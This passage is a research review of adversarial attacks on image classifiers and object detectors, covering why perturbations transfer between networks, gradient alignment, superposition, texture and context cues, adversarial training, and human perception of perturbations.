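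They used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and tries to push the score past the decision threshold by a margin. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
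| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Type of backbone (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. The backbone matters most with AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data matter more with CW-EOT. CW-EOT perturbations have to survive random transformations, so they may rely less on the details of one architecture and more on patterns that several networks learned from the same data. The two attacks also differ in their margin, which could also be responsible.

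Shared starting parameters can't explain the whole effect of pretraining. In 750 of the 870 comparisons behind this estimate, the two networks have different backbones, so they can't start from the same parameters. Even if a shared starting point made every attack succeed in the other 120, that would account for only about 14 of the 21 points under CW-EOT. Networks with different architectures must therefore acquire some of the same weaknesses from the same pretraining data or task. However, the settings for later training also differed between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate pretraining.

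Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images on their own surrogates, but the average transfer rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or its complete training data. By this measure, the average rose to 64.5%. This figure is an upper bound, because each image gets 60 to 80 attempts and only one has to work, but it shows that failed transfer from one surrogate is poor evidence that a network is robust.

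Each of the 60 networks comes from a single training run, and it is unknown whether these effects are the same size in object detectors. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on detectors, which combined two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 with three datasets of ships and all combinations of them. Because all of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, the design can't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the head. Crossing three backbones with three heads and two kinds of pretraining would take 18 detectors and give 306 ordered pairs.

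### Aligned gradients

Shared backbones and data describe which detectors are similar, but not how the similarity makes a perturbation transfer. Gradients supply that step. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target detector's loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$L_T(x+\delta)-L_T(x)\approx g_T\cdot\delta$$

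If the attacker limits the L2 norm of the perturbation to $\epsilon$ and follows the surrogate's gradient, then $\delta=\epsilon\,g_S/\|g_S\|_2$ and the rise is

$$\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With an L-infinity budget, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)$ and the rise is

$$\epsilon\sum_i g_{T,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})$$

A perturbation should transfer if the surrogate's and target's loss gradients with respect to the image point in similar directions and the target's gradient is large. If the gradients are perpendicular, an L2 perturbation along the surrogate's gradient has no first-order effect on the target's loss, however well it works on the surrogate.

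Even a small alignment can matter. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.001. Directions with a cosine of 0.05 are still almost perpendicular, but their cosine is nearly 40 times larger. To first order, an attacker with that alignment could match the effect of a direct attack on the target by making the perturbation 20 times as large. This may be feasible, since direct attacks often need only tiny perturbations.

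Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) developed this analysis in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits, faces and Android apps. Perturbations transferred better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were more closely aligned and when the target's gradient was larger. They also transferred better from surrogates whose loss varied less between training runs.

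The evidence from detectors is indirect. Xie and colleagues suggested that different architectures produce roughly perpendicular perturbations, and tested the idea by adding perturbations together. DAG's perturbation for the ZFNet version of Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's mAP to 3.61, and with the perturbation for the VGG16 version added, the mAP was 3.98. The VGG16 version's mAP was 5.92 with its own perturbation alone and 7.00 with both. Each perturbation thus had little effect on the detector it was not computed on, as expected if the two detectors' gradients are nearly perpendicular.

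The combination also transferred better to a third detector, R-FCN with ResNet-101. The two perturbations lowered its mAP by 2.2 and 3.3 points separately and by 6.5 points together. The effects on the loss should add up in this way if the formula holds, although mAP does not change in proportion to the loss. Shuffling the combined perturbation's rows and columns removed nearly all of its effect, so the larger amount of noise did not cause the bigger drop.

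Results at different budgets provide another clue. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports mAP for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the surrogate, and Mask R-CNN with the same backbone. Converted to the share of mAP lost, the results are:

| Budget (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 6% | 16% | 38% | 86% | 99% |
| Mask R-CNN (target) | 5% | 14% | 32% | 69% | 92% |

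At the smallest budgets, the target lost almost as much as the surrogate. This suggests closely aligned gradients, which would make sense because Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added branch that outlines objects. The gap widens at a budget of 8, where the straight-line approximation is less reliable. No test used random noise, so part of the damage at the smallest budgets may be unrelated to gradients.

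Researchers could test the formula directly by computing $g_S$ and $g_T$ for many pairs of detectors and checking whether it predicts which perturbations transfer. They would have to use comparable losses, such as the raw score of the box on the same dog, because the training losses of two detectors can differ in scale and in the boxes they cover.

### Non-robust features

Gradient alignment leaves open why two networks that different people trained should have similar gradients at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that both networks learn the same non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. If the label $y$ is either +1 or −1 and a feature has the value $f(x)$, the feature is useful when

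$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

and non-robust when the average is no longer positive after an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\le 0$$

For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Training a network only for accuracy would encourage it to use this texture, even though people don't notice it. An attacker who adds the texture to a photograph of a dog would then mislead every network that relies on it.

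To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a classifier gave them a wrong label, and then changed the labels to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that were useful for recognising real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also compared several architectures and found that those that learned more from such a training set were more vulnerable to perturbations transferred from the original classifier. This links non-robust features to transfer as well as to the existence of adversarial examples.

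The replies narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one classifier but did not transfer to others, even ones with the same architecture and training data. New networks trained on these images and their false labels learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Some perturbations therefore exploit flaws of a single network, and non-robust features can explain only the part of an attack that transfers. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from another network's mistakes on unperturbed images. A network trained on perturbed images may likewise be partly copying what the first network learned, so its success does not prove that the perturbations consist of features from the data.

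All of these experiments used image classifiers. The deepfake study adds some support, since shared pretraining and training data would have the effects it found if networks learn the same non-robust features from the same images. Mamede and colleagues offer this interpretation, but they did not measure features or gradients. DAG's stronger transfer between object detectors with overlapping training images also supports it, though much less clearly. DAG barely transferred between ZFNet and VGG16 versions of a detector trained on the same images, so shared data alone does not ensure transfer. Either the backbones learned different non-robust features from those images, or DAG mostly exploited flaws specific to one detector.

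### Interference between features in superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 100 units can represent more than 100 features if it assigns each one a direction in the space of its values and allows the directions to overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most features are absent from any given image, so they seldom interfere. An attacker can deliberately create interference by slightly changing many unrelated features whose directions overlap with that of the feature they want to alter.

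Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best perturbation for a small linear network. The network compresses its inputs with a matrix $W_e$ and scores class $c$ by comparing the result with a direction $w_c$. To change the prediction from class $j$ to class $k$ with a limited L2 norm, the attacker should choose

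$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes, A, B, C and D, in two dimensions, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second network is identical except that C and D have swapped places. The table shows how much each unit of evidence raises the score of B relative to A:

| Evidence | First network | Second network | Perturbation from the first network |
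|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 |

On the first network, the perturbation raises B relative to A by 4. Half of this comes from C and D, which should be irrelevant to the choice between A and B. On the second network, the changes to C and D cancel the changes to A and B, so the total is 0. Both networks can read the same evidence, but they arrange it differently, so the perturbation does not transfer. In the previous formula, this means their gradients are perpendicular. Superposition may therefore explain gradient alignment, so the two accounts are compatible.

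Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to appear with one partner, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Correlations in the training data can make separately trained networks vulnerable to the same perturbations.

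These transfer results come only from the small synthetic networks. Stevinson and colleagues also studied transformer image classifiers, but there they tested whether interference between classes predicts the structure of an attack, not whether the attack transfers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when they compressed ten classes into two dimensions, but fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps parameters small, raised the correlation again without a deliberate bottleneck, because the network then used fewer dimensions.

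Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18 image classifiers, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of features. The values were easier to reconstruct in adversarially trained classifiers. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but values that vary in fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct. A multi-step attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks disturb many features at once. They suggest that superposition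 could also explain transfer, but they did not test this.

It is uncertain whether this mechanism matters for object detectors. COCO has only 80 classes, and a typical detector computes several hundred features at each position, so the class directions in the head need not overlap. Any important interference would probably be among the much larger number of features inside the backbone. Detectors that share pretraining images might arrange those features similarly, which would connect superposition with the effects of shared backbones and pretraining. Researchers could check whether such similarities between two detectors predict transfer between them.

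### The asymmetry between Deformable DETR and YOLO

Huang, Ren and colleagues attribute the asymmetry in their results to differences between the detectors' heads and training objectives. They did not test this, and such differences alone can't explain why transfer works better in one direction, because the detectors differ by the same amount in both. The same objection applies to explanations based on shared backbones or similar arrangements of features in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues' proof implies that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations, so transfer between them should work equally well both ways.

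Transfer can be asymmetric because the rise in loss depends on the length of the target's gradient as well as the angle between the two gradients, which is the same in both directions. Suppose the cosine of the angle is 0.5, and the gradients of the scores have lengths of 10 for YOLO and 2 for Deformable DETR. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 from Deformable DETR then changes YOLO's score by 5, while one from YOLO changes Deformable DETR's score by only 1. Whether the attack hides an object depends on the size of this change relative to the score's distance from the detection threshold. If YOLO's scores are all five times larger, they also lie five times further from the threshold, so the larger change gives no advantage.

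The surrogate might also rely on more features than the target does. Suppose that, over four pixels, Deformable DETR's loss has a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1), while YOLO's has a gradient of (1, 1, 0, 0) because YOLO uses only the first two. With an L-infinity budget of 1, a perturbation from Deformable DETR changes all four pixels and raises YOLO's loss by 2, as much as YOLO's own perturbation would. A perturbation from YOLO changes two pixels and raises Deformable DETR's loss by 2 out of a possible 4. Non-robust features could therefore also explain the asymmetry if one detector's features are largely a subset of the other's. Nobody has shown this for YOLO and Deformable DETR.

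A third possibility is that optimisation works better on some surrogates. This effect can be large, as the driving models show. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN with Swin-T removed 66% of Mask2Former's mAP, but those from Mask2Former, which has the same backbone, removed only 30% of Faster R-CNN's. Mask2Former was a weak surrogate against every other model, which is enough to explain most of the difference. Deformable DETR may likewise have produced a strong pattern. Huang, Ren and colleagues compared patterns in five simulated weather conditions, with example images showing YOLOv5's detections. Deformable DETR's pattern had the highest success rate in three conditions, ahead of the patterns from three YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN.

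Differences between the target detectors probably also affect transfer rates. In one of the paper's tests, plain white clothing hid people from YOLOv2 in 14% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in only 5%. Any pattern seems more successful against a detector that misses more people whatever they wear. The transfer rates for individual pairs of detectors are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the pattern from YOLOv2 succeeds on Faster R-CNN 77% to 79% of the time at IoU thresholds up to 0.5, far above the 4% to 30% it gives for transfer from YOLO.

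Mamede and colleagues found no consistent, statistically significant asymmetries in transfer among their 60 classifiers. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.3 percentage points lower than in the opposite direction. Under CW-EOT, it was 0.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.3 to 9.1. These are averages over large groups, so individual pairs may still be asymmetric, but these results give no reason to expect transformers to be better surrogates in general. The comparison with AdvSerial is also imperfect, because its Deformable DETR has a ResNet-50 backbone and uses a transformer only after it.

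The gradient formula is the only proposed explanation that predicts asymmetry without further assumptions, but Huang, Ren and colleagues did not measure gradients. The formula is also least reliable for large, visible changes such as theirs, which cover about 85% of a person's body. Researchers could look for the cause by testing every detector as both surrogate and target, then estimating how strong each one's patterns are on average and how easily each one is fooled on average. If Deformable DETR's patterns still worked unusually well on YOLO after accounting for both averages, the next step would be to compare the two detectors' gradients and features.

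## What the attacks show about what detectors learn

A successful attack shows that a detector is sensitive to a pattern, meaning that adding the pattern changes the output, but not that the detector relies on the pattern in ordinary images. Suppose a detector's score for "dog" is a shape feature plus five times a texture feature, and the detection threshold is 0. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the shape feature is 8 and the texture feature is 0.2, so the score is 9. Erasing the texture would lower the score only to 8, and the detector would still find the dog. An attacker who pushes the texture feature to −2, far outside its usual range, lowers the score to −2 and hides the dog.

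To measure how much a network relies on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue from ordinary images and see how much accuracy drops. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues this for image classifiers, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still need the other one more in natural images. The same caution applies to the claims that detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, that they treat texture as evidence of an object, and that finding an object and naming it can fail separately.

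### Surroundings as evidence

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, hid objects with a patch that did not touch them. The patch sat in the top-left corner and covered less than 6% of the image. They optimised it to lower YOLOv2's probability for one class at the positions of the real objects. They also ignored false detections on the patch itself when calculating mAP, so the attack could succeed only by affecting the real objects. The table gives the results on PASCAL VOC:

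| Patch in the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| White | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Out-of-context | 75.9 |
| Optimised for each image | 55.4 |

The optimised patch removed 20.6 points, while the other patches changed almost nothing. YOLOv2 is therefore sensitive to the corner but does not rely on it, since covering the corner in white did no harm. It may still rely on surroundings closer to the object, which are probably more informative than a corner.

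The attack may also work without any learned use of context. In a deep convolutional network, each position in the last layer receives information from the whole image. A patch with unrestricted pixel values can produce extreme feature values that spread to the object's position, even if the detector never learned to use the corners of an image as evidence about objects. The results for individual classes do not show whether learned context explains the attack. A universal version of the patch lowered average precision from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes and from 87.6 to 42.1 for trains. Both usually appear in typical settings, such as the sky or a railway line, but so do dining tables, whose average precision hardly changed (77.4 to 77.1).

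Saha and colleagues then trained YOLOv2 to use less context. For a detected object with confidence $y$ and box $B$, they calculate how strongly the features $A^k_{ij}$ at each position of an intermediate layer influence $y$, and add a term to the training loss:

$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad L_{\text{context}}=-\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

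If 60% of the influence comes from inside the box, the term is −0.6. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside. They compared this method, Grad-Defense, with several others, including the two in the last rows of the table, and computed a new universal patch for each detector:

| Version of YOLOv2 | No attack | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 |
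| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Later layers limited to single-position filters | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Grad-Defense almost halved the damage from the patch and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point, so much of the sensitivity to distant pixels was unnecessary for ordinary accuracy. The last two versions resisted the patch better but lost 11 and 17 points on clean images. Reduced use of context may not explain all of those losses, because both methods also change other things. Pasted objects cover parts of the training images. Single-position filters limit the area of the image that affects the output at each position, which makes large objects harder to detect even for a detector that doesn't use surroundings. This fits the results by class. Average precision fell from 77.0 to 43.0 for sofas and from 80.6 to 51.7 for cats, which often fill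 much of the picture, but only from 79.5 to 74.0 for cars.

In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) came closer to measuring reliance because they started by removing pixels. They looked for minimal sufficient pixel sets. A set is sufficient if it still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces all other pixels, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. On COCO, 62.45% of the sets were at least partly outside the detector's box.

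This figure probably overstates how much detectors use context. A set counts as "not completely inside" even if only a few of its pixels lie outside the box, and a detector may need a thin strip of background to see the object's outline. Mostly masked images are also very different from ordinary ones, so the sets may depend on the masking value. A sufficient set is also not always a necessary one. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for a detection, neither set shows which of them the detector uses when both are visible. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found only one set per detection, although they note that images often have several sets for a classifier.

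They tested the sets by blurring, shifting or otherwise altering their pixels in a single step. With YOLO, altering the pixels inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, and altering those outside removed it in 3.3%. Successful changes outside the box were smaller, averaging 948 pixels compared with 3,001 inside. With RT-DETR, the rates were only 0.10% and 0.07%. The pixels outside the box therefore sometimes matter, but altering them alone rarely removes a detection.

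BlackCAtt, the attack that Navaratnarajah and colleagues built on these sets, can also restrict other attacks to the same pixels. Square Attack, an existing black-box method, made objects vanish from YOLO's output in 27.7% of cases while changing about 99% of the image. Restricted to the sufficient set, it succeeded in 24.0% of cases while changing about 7%. This suggests that the sets contain many of the pixels that matter. But an attack limited to the object itself might do as well, so a useful control would be an equally large random selection of pixels from inside the box.

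Other attacks leave the same ambiguity. CAA's context-based helpers improved success only slightly over random ones, and AFOG's learned map can spread to the background for reasons unrelated to recognition. Researchers could measure reliance on context more directly by replacing the background of ordinary photographs, except for a narrow margin around each object, and comparing how much accuracy each detector loses.

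### Texture as evidence

The most striking evidence that detectors treat texture as an object comes from detectors trained to resist patches. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines adversarial training with textures worn by people. A detector trained with one such method, AT-Mix, had a false positive rate of 46.9% on inputs that contained the texture but no person.

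This could happen because of the training data. If an adversarial texture appears in 1,000 training images and a person is wearing it in every one, the texture predicts a person perfectly. The detector can then reduce its training loss by learning to recognise the texture instead of the partly covered person. Adding 1,000 images of the texture without a person would make the texture alone useless as a clue.

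Huang, Ren and colleagues use this idea in their training method, InsCAT. It makes the features of a person wearing the texture similar to those of the same person without it, and separates both from the features of the bare texture. The false positive rate fell to 7.3%. Average precision under attack on simulated driving scenes was 82.3%, 11.1 points higher than with the best competing method, so the detector did not need the shortcut to resist the patches.

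These results show that a detector can learn to use texture as evidence, but not that detectors generally do. The defence created the link between texture and person. A patch of this kind normally makes the detector less likely to report a person, but after the defence training, the same kind of pattern made it more likely to. Learning about ordinary detectors would require measuring the false positive rate on bare textures for a detector that had never seen adversarial patches, and comparing it with the rate for ordinary patterned fabric.

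The broader idea that neural networks prefer texture to shape comes from experiments on classifiers. In a well-known test, researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. Burgert and colleagues argue that the test favours this result because the texture covers the background, which strengthens its signal, and still contains pieces of outlines. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

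Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A ResNet-50 classifier with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was suppressed and 83% with the 3 by 3 grid, but only 28% with the 6 by 6 grid. People kept 76% of theirs with the 6 by 6 grid. The network therefore seemed to depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

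The comparison between texture and shape is less clear than these percentages suggest, because the two suppression methods differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing would presumably have lowered accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. Comparing networks on the same altered images avoids these problems. A modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept with the fine grid from 28% to 62%. The same architecture can therefore rely on local shape to very different degrees, so a result for one ResNet does not necessarily apply to all detectors with a ResNet backbone.

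### Finding and naming objects

Attacks can damage the label while mostly sparing the box, as EBAD did with YOLOv3 in the 2026 benchmark. Fine-tuning improved YOLOv3's labels much more than its boxes. Winter and colleagues trained it further on unaltered PASCAL VOC images and then tested it on images altered by EBAD with a budget of 10. CSR, which requires a correct label, rose from 42.1 to 60.9, but $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, which ignores labels, rose only from 64.7 to 65.6. YOLOv3 had originally learned the 80 classes of COCO, while PASCAL VOC has 20, so the extra training may simply have made it less likely to choose labels that never occur in the test images.

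The attack's loss is another likely reason for the separation. EBAD minimises the training loss for a list that contains a false label but mostly correct boxes, so the loss penalises moving those boxes. EBAD's success shows that an attacker can change labels while preserving boxes, but this does not require the detector to use separate features for classification and localisation. Zhang and Wang had found that attacks on either task also damaged the other, which suggests that the tasks share many features and separate mainly in the head.

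The results of Saha and colleagues fit this view. Their corner patch lowered mAP to 55.4 when they optimised it against the class probability, and to 58.5 when they optimised a version against objectness, although the objectness attack used up to 2,000 steps per image instead of 250. A patch in the same distant area could therefore interfere with either output.

Natural image damage, such as blur, fog or random noise, would better test whether detectors use different features to find objects and to name them, because it isn't designed to affect one output more than another. If one kind of damage mainly lowered $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ and another mainly lowered the share of found objects that were labelled correctly, the difference would be harder to attribute to the attack's loss.

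### Adversarial training as a test

Adversarial training offers another way to find out whether a detector needs the features that an attack exploits. If training removes the sensitivity with little loss of clean accuracy, the features were probably dispensable. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 for 50 epochs on different versions of the PASCAL VOC training images. The table gives mAP on clean and altered test images:

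| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, 10 | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD, 50 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points. It helped less against strong EBAD attacks, but replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under those attacks from 53.5 to 64.8, with almost no further loss of clean mAP. Winter and colleagues conclude that training on attacks with different goals makes the detector learn more robust features for both localisation and classification.

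As a control, fine-tuning on clean images raised mAP against weak EBAD attacks from 22.0 to 48.7, about half the improvement from training on OSFD images. That half cannot come from learning to resist perturbations, because the clean images contained none. Against OSFD attacks, clean fine-tuning made almost no difference, so the improvement from training on OSFD images must come from the alterations in those images.

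A larger problem is that the defended detectors were probably never tested against attacks optimised for them. Winter and colleagues used "the same set of attacks" as on the original detectors and do not describe recomputing the perturbations. The scores also suggest that they reused the old ones. After training on OSFD images, YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images, 73.6 under weak EBAD attacks and 73.9 under weak CAA attacks. Perturbations optimised against the defended detector would be unlikely to raise its score above the clean one.

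If the perturbations came from the original detector, the experiment measures transfer from YOLOv3 to a fine-tuned copy. Training made the copy insensitive to the patterns that had fooled the original, and those patterns contributed little to its ordinary accuracy. But the copy may have new weaknesses that an attacker with access to its gradients could exploit. The figure of 69.1 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the defended detector's mAP under a white-box OSFD attack.

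The training also raised YOLOv3's mAP from 22.4 to 69.8 on OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN, so YOLOv3 learned more than how to recognise perturbations previously computed on itself. This does not establish resistance to new attacks, because different surrogates may still leave similar traces when they use the same attack loss and transformations.

An earlier case shows how misleading such tests can be. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* re-examined a defence called AARD, which had a reported average precision of 41.5 under a classification attack. When the attack took smaller steps within the same budget, average precision fell to 0.7. AARD used an extra network to recognise altered images, but this network worked only when the perturbation was large, so several small updates could get past it.

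### Adversarially pretrained backbones

Most adversarial training for detectors starts from a backbone pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* instead starts from backbones pretrained on adversarial images and then applies adversarial training to the whole detector. The tests recomputed each attack on the finished detector, using 20 steps and a budget of 8. The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

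| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Training for robustness reduced performance on clean images far more here than in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. Even the better of the two defended detectors lost 10.7 points. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, but much of the gap is probably because this training keeps computing new perturbations as the detector changes, so the detector can't just learn to ignore a fixed set of patterns.

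The loss of clean accuracy would be expected if ordinary detectors use non-robust features that help on ordinary images. However, adversarial training with an ordinary backbone lowered accuracy by 21.9 points, and the new recipe, which uses a robust backbone, recovered about half of that. Much of the loss therefore came from how the detector was trained rather than from robustness itself, perhaps because detection datasets are too small for adversarial training to work well. The new recipe also changes the optimiser and the learning rate, so this table alone does not show how much the backbone contributed.

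Both defended detectors withstood the box attack better than the classification attack. Part of this difference may come from the metric, because average precision tolerates inaccurate boxes, so the result doesn't necessarily show that features for finding objects are more robust. A 100 by 100 pixel box can shift 33 pixels sideways before its IoU with the original falls to 0.5, whereas any wrong label counts as an error. Repeating the comparison at stricter IoU thresholds would show how much of the difference comes from this tolerance.

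### Effects on human perception

If a perturbation exploited only flaws in artificial networks, it should not influence people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether perturbations computed on image classifiers also influence people. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. One version was perturbed to make networks classify it as a cat, the other as a truck. Participants had unlimited time to choose the version that looked more like a cat. Because the underlying photograph was the same, only the perturbations could systematically influence the choice.

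With a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The effect was small but statistically reliable across 389 participants, and it grew with larger budgets. A classifier that was not used to create the perturbations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time.

People's choices depended on more than how distorted each image was. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed the same pair and asked which version looked more like a truck, the answers changed with the question. In another experiment, one version contained the perturbation and the other contained its mirror image, which has the same size and statistics but no longer lines up with the photograph. People still preferred the version with the original perturbation.

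These experiments again show that people are sensitive to adversarial perturbations but do not rely on them. Participants made few mistakes when classifying a single altered image, even with a perturbation budget of 16. The perturbation influenced their answers only when they could not choose based on the main content of the image. A network gives the same patterns much more weight and changes its label completely.

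The type of network also affected people's judgments somewhat. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional classifier and a transformer with similar accuracy. When participants chose between the two, they more often judged the transformer's version closer to the intended class. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. People and networks may therefore share some sensitivity to faint changes in shape, not only to texture.

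Studies of more visible patterns disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict which label a machine would give to strange images, including some that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement and attributed much of it to educated guesses. If the choices are "banana" and "bus", for example, people may choose "banana" just because they see a yellow blotch. Once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance. The method of Veerabadran and colleagues is less open to this objection because the perturbations were faint and both images had the same content.

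*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images which fool the most robust classifiers often fool people as well. This complicates measurements of robustness, because the original label of such an image may no longer be correct, and a network that disagrees with it has not clearly made a mistake. The same could apply to detectors under strong attacks such as EBAD with a budget of 50, which visibly distorts the image.

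Adversarial training does not necessarily make networks classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one labeled an image a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority opinion of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

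The experiment's design partly guarantees the classifiers' low scores. Whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed, so the average for all four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have consistently matched people's choices, but none did. In a second test without this constraint, Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other robust classifiers on the same images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree.

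### From classifiers to detectors

The experiments on human perception and on texture versus shape all used classifiers, so their relevance to detectors depends on how similar the two kinds of network are. Many detectors start from backbones trained as classifiers, and robust pretraining on ImageNet appears to carry over to detection. A detector could therefore inherit some of its backbone's sensitivities, including any that people share.

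But training for detection also changes the backbone and adds a different task. A classifier can correctly identify a boat from the water around it, whereas a detector also has to draw a box around the boat. This could make a detector depend more on outlines and less on background or texture. However, detectors often have to recognise small or partly hidden objects, and context may be more useful for those. None of the human experiments asked people to find an object, so they provide no direct evidence about localisation.

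A comparable experiment on localisation could show people two versions of the same street scene, one with a perturbation that makes a detector report a pedestrian at a marked position and the other with that perturbation mirrored. People would then choose the version more likely to have a pedestrian at that position. If they chose the first more often, they would share some of the detector's sensitivity at that position, and not just a general association with the label.

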